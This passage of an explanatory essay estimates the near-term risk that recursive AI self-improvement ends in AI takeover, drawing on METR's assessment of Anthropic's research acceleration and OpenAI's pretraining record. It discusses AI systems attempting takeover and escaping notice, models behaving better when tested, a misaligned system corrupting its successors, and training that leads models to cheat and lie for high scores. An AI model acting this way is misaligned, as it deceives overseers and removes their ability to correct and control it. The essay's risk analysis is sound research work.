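# Why the near-term risk from self-improving AI is so hard to bound

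## What is being estimated

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do a larger share of the work. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to fit years of ordinary AI progress into months. Some forecasters now expect an explosion to begin in 2027 and worry that it could end with AI systems permanently taking control from governments. Estimates of how likely that is differ widely, partly because people are estimating different things.

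The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of self-improving AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. But the argument gives no reason to think that the improvements would stay large or speed up. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord, an online list of AI predictions, marks as wrong.

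Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different thresholds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI reports "early signs" of it in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The two companies may agree on the facts and only be using the term differently. The broader sense is better for estimating risk, because progress can speed up a great deal while humans still do part of the work.

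An intelligence explosion could also be a rapid increase in either the quality of AI labour or its quantity. Good had in mind the first, with each machine cleverer than the last. Many mathematical models instead track efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. If efficiency grows explosively, a company gets a vastly larger AI workforce of the same quality, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. The essay treats the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also use some of that labour to make their successors more intelligent.

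### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network. It uses a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question or a program with a bug, into an output. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights in two main stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each fragment of a vast body of text and computer code from the fragments before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Engineers track the average error, called the pretraining loss. A large run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a company can afford only a few such runs.

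Reinforcement learning then trains the predictor to carry out tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be an automatic test, a person or another model. A task together with its grader is called an environment. This training reinforces whatever behaviour earned the score, including tricks that fooled the grader. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that it produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Christiano co-invented a widely used form of this training and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group.

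Developers also work out what to do differently in both stages next time. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training runs) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). Most experiments are small training runs that test an idea before developers try it in a large run. Skill at choosing directions and experiments, and at learning from the results, is called research taste. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, treats taste and coding as the two skills AI needs to automate this work.

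Computing power, or compute, limits all of it. A developer has to divide its chips among training the next model, running experiments (experiment compute) and running finished models for customers or its own research. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same amount of compute. It is the part of AI progress that AI researchers could speed up most directly, since new ideas can spread through a company in days while new chip factories take years. But AI researchers need chips to run on, and their experiments need more. If experiment compute stays scarce, it becomes a bottleneck, meaning an input that limits progress however abundant the others become. For this reason, further automation of coding matters less and less in the AI Futures Project's simulations, and most of the further gains come from improving taste.

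### Milestones that people confuse

AI can do anywhere from a little to all of the work in the loop just described. Forecasters have named several points in this range, and headlines tend to conflate them.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| AI that assists research | AI writes code and runs experiments; people choose the questions and judge the results |
| Automated coder | AI could replace the entire coding staff of an AI project |
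| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather keep the AI alone than keep only the best human researchers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Takeover | AI systems have gained control that governments and other human institutions cannot take back |

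The definitions from automated coder to superintelligence come from the AI Futures Project. The wording for the superhuman AI researcher follows the group's later version in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Late 2026 falls somewhere in the upper rows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities and risks. METR found that the company's progress has roughly doubled in pace, largely because human researchers use AI as a research assistant, and that those researchers remain in control of the process.

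Every row except the last describes an ability. The last row, takeover, is an outcome that no ability guarantees. A superhuman AI researcher might be hopeless at running a military campaign or persuading a parliament, and the group that built the ladder calls its translation from research skill to general capability very rough. Even AI that beats experts at everything might still do what people ask of it. Takeover could also happen before AI reaches the top of the ladder, because systems with a large enough lead in a few fields, such as hacking or weapons design, might manage it while still lagging in others. People could permanently lose control before anyone outside a data centre noticed.

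### The event and its four parts

The risk being estimated is the probability that, within a fixed period such as the twelve months from December 2026, recursive self-improvement produces AI systems able to overpower human institutions, and those systems do so.

That wording excludes a general or chief executive using AI to seize power, a slow shift of decisions from people to machines over decades, an AI-assisted pandemic that kills many people but leaves governments in charge, and a takeover by AI systems developed through progress at ordinary speed. Each of these dangers needs its own estimate, and a low figure for the event above would not mean that any of them is unlikely.

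For the event to happen, four things must all be true. Let $R$ stand for the loop running away in time, $C$ for the result being capable enough, $A$ for an attempt at takeover, and $F$ for the failure of everyone else to stop it. Then

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(R)\times P(C\mid R)\times P(A\mid R,C)\times P(F\mid R,C,A)$$

where the bar means "given that". Each factor asks how likely one condition is in a world where all the earlier ones already hold.

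| Factor | Question | Sections that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| $P(R)$ | Does self-improvement pack years of AI progress into months before the horizon ends? | How much AI is speeding up AI research now; How much of AI research AI can do alone; The feedback loop and its sensitivity to small errors; Estimating returns to research and the limit set by computing power |
| $P(C\mid R)$ | If so, could the resulting systems overpower human institutions? | Whether skill at AI research carries over to everything else; What overpowering human institutions would take |
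| $P(A\mid R,C)$ | If they could, do they try? | Whether such systems would turn on people, and whether it would be noticed |
| $P(F\mid R,C,A)$ | If they try, does everyone fail to stop them? | What overpowering human institutions would take; Whether such systems would turn on people, and whether it would be noticed |
| The product | How likely is the whole chain? | Turning the parts into one probability |

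The distinction between $C$ and $F$ needs care because systems that could overpower everyone might still be stopped. Capability here means that the systems would win an open contest once it was under way. They might be stopped before then or by luck, for example if an engineer reads the logs and cuts the power, another company's AI flags the plan, or the systems make their attempt too soon.

The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it does not assume that the four conditions are independent, and they almost certainly are not. How well staff at an AI company could catch a hostile system today is weak evidence about $F$, because $F$ applies only in a world where progress has already run away and people have had little time to study the systems they are trying to stop. Similarly, good behaviour from current models is evidence about $A$ only to the extent that much stronger models,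 built largely by other models, would inherit it.

Published figures often cover only part of the product. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, absent any slowdown, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. That is roughly $P(R)\times P(C\mid R)$, which leaves out the chance that such systems try to do so and succeed. Other forecasts cover only the explosion itself or use a later date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, one guest put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 20% and another put it at more than 50%.

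### Best guesses and upper bounds

A best guess is the figure a forecaster would bet on. An upper bound is a figure that the evidence shows the risk does not exceed, and it can be far higher than the best guess. Suppose a forecaster thinks a fully informed observer would be equally likely to put the risk at 0.1%, 1% or 20%. The best guess is the average, about 7%, but the upper bound is 20% because nothing rules that figure out. Someone deciding whether to build the next model may well care more about the bound.

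A claim that a risk is "very low" sets an upper bound on that risk, and readers should judge it as one. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material from the company, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still be very low, but the report does not demonstrate that it is.

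Much of the difficulty is that a test can find no danger without providing much evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and a test that never raises false alarms doesn't detect it. If the test would catch the tendency 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 2%. If it would catch it only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 18%, so the result provides almost no evidence of safety. The strength of the evidence depends on the test's chance of catching the tendency, which drops if the model behaves better when it is being tested.

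Properly bounding the risk therefore takes effort and access. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR described a project that produced a "statement bounding risk" without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR attributed this to the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access.

Because no factor in the formula can exceed 1, the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If someone could show that the chance of a runaway loop within twelve months is below 1%, the whole risk would also be below 1%, and there would be no need to settle questions about motives or weapons. A firm upper bound on any other factor, given that the earlier conditions hold, would also limit the total risk. For the last three factors, however, that bound would have to hold for systems that do not exist yet.

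### Why a horizon of months matters

A longer horizon raises the probability of the event because the self-improvement loop has more time to run. It also gives people more time to respond, and most of their responses run on cycles longer than a year.

Governments are the clearest example. Constitutions fix when elections happen, regardless of the state of the technology. Agreements to slow down together would take longer still, because each party must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War arms-control agreement, as proof that such verification is possible, but notes that the infrastructure and trust behind such regimes took decades to build. Even expert advice has lagged. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, the International AI Safety Report, an annual survey of the evidence, had to be updated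 early because a yearly cycle was too slow.

An intelligence explosion would probably speed up the work that creates the risk more than the safety research that reduces it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that larger jumps between releases remove the chance to learn from the harm done by models of middling power, and that a single misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with those of its developers) could deliberately corrupt every system built after it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that each new model arrives sooner than the last, leaving less time to check it before it starts helping to build the next.

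Noahpinion, an economics blog, doubts that any of this is specific to an explosion. It argues that ordinary progress has taken AI from failing at simple addition to solving problems beyond human mathematicians in about three years, so an explosion might be neither more dangerous than the present pace nor easy to tell apart from it. That is a fair point about where AI ends up, since steady progress could reach the same abilities some years later. The argument is weaker on timing. Over several years, an annual report comes out several times, at least one election takes place, and researchers can study a few generations of models before the dangerous one, but perhaps none of that happens in eight months.

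Measurement also lags behind model development. The conclusions of METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic's staff had been working with the stronger Mythos Preview since March at the latest. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so METR's later eleven-week investigation inside the company lasted longer than the typical gap between models. Benchmark scores began to climb faster around October 2025, but METR's estimate of how much faster did not come out until November 2026.

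## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one company. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

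A doubling is still well short of an intelligence explosion, since fitting five years of progress into six months would take ten times the old pace. But the finding led many forecasters to expect an explosion sooner, because a runaway loop would start at a company where AI already speeds up research. How much to trust the finding depends on how METR got the number and how much of the evidence others can check.

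### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, figures on code output and AI agent spending, and internal staff surveys, according to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprints. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Their scope was wide but set in advance, and it excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

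METR's main public measure is an index of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. As in the scoring of standardised exams, it estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which the writer Benjamin Todd thinks probably contains more coding and agentic tasks (longer jobs that a model carries out by itself) than Epoch AI's index does.

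The speed-up is a change of slope in this index. An analyst plots the scores of Anthropic's best models against time, fits one straight line to the period before October 2025 and another to the period after it, and divides the slopes:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{b_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}}}$$

where $b$ is the number of index points gained per year. If the index rose by 14 points a year before the break and by 27 a year after it, the speed-up would be 27/14, or about 1.9.

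METR's estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also tried other analyses and then weighed all the evidence it had seen.

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

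The second row qualifies the first. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the noise in one way of doing the calculation, and other defensible ways give figures as low as 1.1, which is almost no acceleration.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. The field may have sped up less than Anthropic, or Anthropic may have spent part of the year catching up with its rivals, as Todd suggested in the spring to explain Anthropic's strong scores. The figure could also be too low for the field, because METR had Anthropic's unreleased models and presumably few of anyone else's.

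Unreleased models make a good deal of difference to these estimates. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Zvi grants that the public models alone could support the view that there was a single jump, when Mythos Preview arrived in the spring, with the old pace before and after it. He thinks the internal scores rule this out.

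### How much of the increase AI caused

A trend can steepen for many reasons, most obviously more compute. When Mythos Preview scored well above trend, Todd and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* both raised the possibility of an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A jump caused by a larger run would be temporary, because no company can keep enlarging its runs that quickly.

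Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but after looking at the compute records, METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. The remaining explanations are better ideas, more researchers, earlier research producing results and help from AI. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's part has grown since. Infobae reports that METR estimates AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration for October 2026, though METR considers this number very uncertain.

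The two figures together give the speed-up due to AI. The pace is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72:

$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx 1.7$$

Splitting the acceleration in proportional terms, as $1.9^{0.8}$, also gives about 1.7. But if the true pace is 1.3 times the old rate, AI's part is about 1.2, and if it is 3 times, AI's part is 2.6. This range doesn't allow for error in the 80%, which is itself a judgement.

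The 1.7 figure also measures only what AI has added since the baseline period. Researchers were already using AI then, so the speed-up relative to no AI help would be somewhat larger.

METR's team did not expect this result, which is one reason to take it seriously. New ideas tend to get harder to find, and progress has depended heavily on growing compute, so METR reasoned that a large acceleration would require some other input to grow very fast. Most of the project's staff now accept a doubling, although they still disagree among themselves.

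### What could bias the estimate

The index mostly contains tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models may be improving faster on the index than on the vaguer work that fills most of a researcher's week. Naam makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI show that the length of real research tasks AI can finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. This is evidence against the forecasts and against treating benchmark trends as trends in useful work. Progress may still have sped up, because growth can fall short of a very steep forecast and still be faster than before.

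Anthropic's early growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make its later growth look fast by comparison. METR lists this among the main reasons its estimate could be too high. In the example above, a baseline of 18 points a year instead of 14 would cut the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.5. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. If progress was unusually slow in those two years, this comparison would overstate the speed-up.

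A developer also produces only a handful of record-setting models a year, so one odd score can shift the trend line. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted a trend of 13.6 index points a year through eight of its models. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that came out soon after and did not set a record, was only 1.0 above it. Anyone measuring the slope that spring would have got quite different answers depending on how they treated Mythos. Newer models have made the estimate steadier, but there are still few points after the break.

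The slope of a benchmark index has also changed before, without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning. METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes at a given success rate) began growing 40% faster that October. Yet in Epoch AI's analysis of possible causes, an index built from one family of coding puzzles showed no acceleration. Those puzzles give a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. An index can therefore start rising faster because developers have found a new method that suits its tasks. Because these causes cannot be distinguished from the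 slope alone, METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent change rests on the other evidence it saw.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months, and a straight line fitted to the whole year doesn't show that increase. The index has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. If AI takes over more of the research, the pace should rise again. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the project and is not confident.

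### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. The project's terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information before publication, and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, and the conclusions did depend on the missing material. METR says that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. It adds that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

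ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints Anthropic's reply, which came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying that the details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

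The roadmap argument is reasonable. If a particular technique doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could speed up everyone else. But the redactions also protect a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text each motive accounts for. Little is publicly known about the mechanism beyond one METR employee's statement, made in a personal capacity, that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration.

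The removed evidence matters more for bounding the risk than for estimating it. Readers can reasonably trust METR's central estimate, since METR had access and no obvious reason to exaggerate. But an upper bound has to rule out higher figures, such as a pace of 3 or a speed-up that is about to become much faster, and most of the evidence that might do so is in the part Anthropic removed.

### Why staff report twelvefold gains

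Anthropic's employees describe a far bigger change than METR measured. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Some of the gap between 12 and 2 comes from how tasks depend on one another, and some from people overestimating their own productivity.

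Amdahl's law covers the first part. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the steps a program must do one after another limit how much extra processors can help. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which only some steps get faster:

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-a)+\dfrac{a}{s}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes, and $S$ is the speed-up of the whole job. If AI makes 60 hours of a 100-hour job 12 times faster, those 60 hours shrink to 5 and the other 40 don't change. The job then takes 45 hours, so $S$ is 100/45, or about 2.2. Even if AI did those 60 hours of work instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, so $S$ could not exceed 2.5.

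| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up at 12 times | Limit, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |

Someone can be right that AI makes their coding 12 times faster and still finish projects only about twice as fast. If coding was 60% of their work, they now spend 40 of every 45 hours on meetings, decisions, waiting for experiments and other things AI has not sped up.

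This limit could also weaken quickly. In the table, raising AI's share of the work from 60% to 90% lifts the overall speed-up from 2.2 to 5.7, even if the AI does each task no faster.

The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they don't. If writing code takes almost no time, sensible researchers do more of the work that code can accomplish, and the gain can be larger than the law implies. But a company's research also depends on compute, so progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated in the spring that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd calculates that this would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace.

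Those figures fit a simple rule in which the speed-up in progress equals the gain in labour productivity raised to the power 0.39. Under this rule, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity speeds up progress 1.2-fold, and a 4-fold gain speeds it up 1.7-fold. Even a true 12-fold gain for every researcher would speed up progress only about 2.6-fold. Under the same rule, METR's figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution implies that researchers' productivity rose about 4-fold. This check is rough, because the exponent comes from one pair of estimates and AI might also help in ways that don't resemble extra labour. But it suggests that by October the true productivity gain was well above Greenblatt's spring figure of 1.6 and well below 12.

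### How far to trust self-reports

METR calls the Slack polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and the polls measure how individuals feel about their own work. Surveys at Anthropic earlier in the year had similar problems. Researchers reported a median gain of 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and the average for Mythos Preview was 4x. METR's May review of Anthropic's risk report found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

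People asked how much AI speeds up their work may also interpret the question differently than intended. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of a fourfold gain, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which staff had no AI but every technical employee did four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considers the claim very unlikely on that reading. A respondent with a looser reading might estimate how long today's output would have taken by hand, including charts, scripts and side experiments that nobody would have bothered to make without AI.

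A survey METR (2026) published in May supports this explanation. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI, but said the value of the work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such effects before.

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a randomized trial from early 2025. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and gave them 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

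The slowdown result is out of date, because those programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much less capable than current models. In newer data that METR (2026) collected with later tools, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although neither result ruled out no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers now refused to do some tasks without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where it helped most. By 2026 it was hard to find programmers willing to work without AI, which a randomized trial requires.

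The programmers in METR's first trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were really about 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives 8, which is still far above 2. That kind of overconfidence can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 12 and 2, unless it grows with the size of the claim. The rest would have to come from the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up, limits on compute, and staff counting extra work of little value.

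Code output is an alternative to self-reports, but it too is an imperfect measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day as they had before AI, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) wrote in July that code volume is hard to convert into research productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR was more positive that month. According to METR's *Notes*, he argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That would be consistent with METR's later finding, as long as productivity per researcher is distinguished from the company's overall pace.

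### OpenAI's pretraining record

Anthropic isn't the only company that seems to have sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track this number and agree limits on it. In its usual form the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

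where $N$ is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the test and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The test text is OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, was the one that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

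Pachocki argues that these seemingly tiny differences in loss have come with new abilities, and that nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute, imply a slowdown, because each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the previous one did.

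The figures of seven and two are not comparable, because the loss reflects only pretraining. From 2023 to 2025, most of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which barely affect the loss. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Dividing by such a slow rate of improvement produces a large ratio even if the overall pace of progress has changed much less.

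The baseline may also be faulty. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi raises the worry that the record doesn't correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to guess, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, the record would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the recent fall look steeper by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts it but accepts it's possible, since OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small.

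Other errors could make the recent progress look too small. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has an unknown floor above zero. Close to that floor, a small fall in loss would correspond to a large gain in ability.

Microsoft has since measured its MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Figures from two companies are rarely comparable like this, but a single score doesn't show how fast Microsoft is progressing.

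OpenAI's account of the cause is quite different from METR's account of Anthropic. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although it says AI made meaningful design contributions to its most recent models. The record supports the claim that progress has sped up at a second leading company, but gives little support to the claim that AI is the main reason. It is also a reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry.

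### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The exact size of the speed-up matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on safety as its models improve. The policy sets an early-warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research at two years of progress in one year.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. The unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more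 informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the November assessment alongside the policy, wrote that the threshold appears to have been crossed. Anthropic had not said that it had crossed the threshold when METR published the review. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

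The disagreement is partly about what to count. METR's central estimate is that the total pace has increased by a factor of about 2, which is right at the threshold, with substantial probability on either side. If only the part due to AI counts, as the wording of Anthropic's August statement suggests, the estimate is about 1.7 or 1.8, and the company is probably still just short. The margin is small either way, since the internal estimates rose during the year and each new model has helped to build the next.

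METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, whether or not they had crossed the threshold, but that judgement does not cover the newer models.

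## How much of AI research AI can do alone

Anthropic's researchers have so far used AI mainly as an assistant. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as seeing some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Whether the doubling grows into something much bigger depends largely on how soon that happens.

### Why the last tasks matter most

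Under Amdahl's law, the share of the work that AI can't do limits how much the whole job can speed up. Halving that share doubles the limit, so going from 98% to 99% automated raises it by the same factor as going from 0% to 50%.

This makes it hard to predict the date of full automation from today's share. AI presumably took over the easiest tasks first, so the pace so far may not hold for the rest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicted that the least automatable tasks would take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At Anthropic, Claude was already producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A bottleneck like that can also disappear quickly. If the next model reviews code as well as a senior engineer, a single release will raise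 the cap sharply.

### Claude's 26%

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes Epoch AI's scale, on which the figure is based. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, so in the strictest sense Claude did none of Anthropic's research alone.

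Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. These records cover code and discussion much better than a decision to drop a project that a researcher makes on a walk, so the index may give too little weight to what people do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

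Any extrapolation from the jump from 1% to 26% in six months depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line adds about 4 percentage points a month. An S-curve, the usual pattern when a new technology spreads, multiplies the odds (AI-led work divided by the rest) by a constant factor each month, here about 1.8.

| Share of work that Claude leads | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
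| 50% | Early 2027 | Autumn 2026 |
| 90% | Late 2027 | Early 2027 |
| 99% | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |

In Todd's own extrapolation, which Zvi quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. This is a reasonable reading of the data, but the two curves in the table pass through the same two points and reach 99% more than half a year apart. Neither curve allows for the last tasks being harder than the first. Even at 99%, people would still be supervising nearly everything, and the time that took would limit the pace of research.

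### What seems to resist automation

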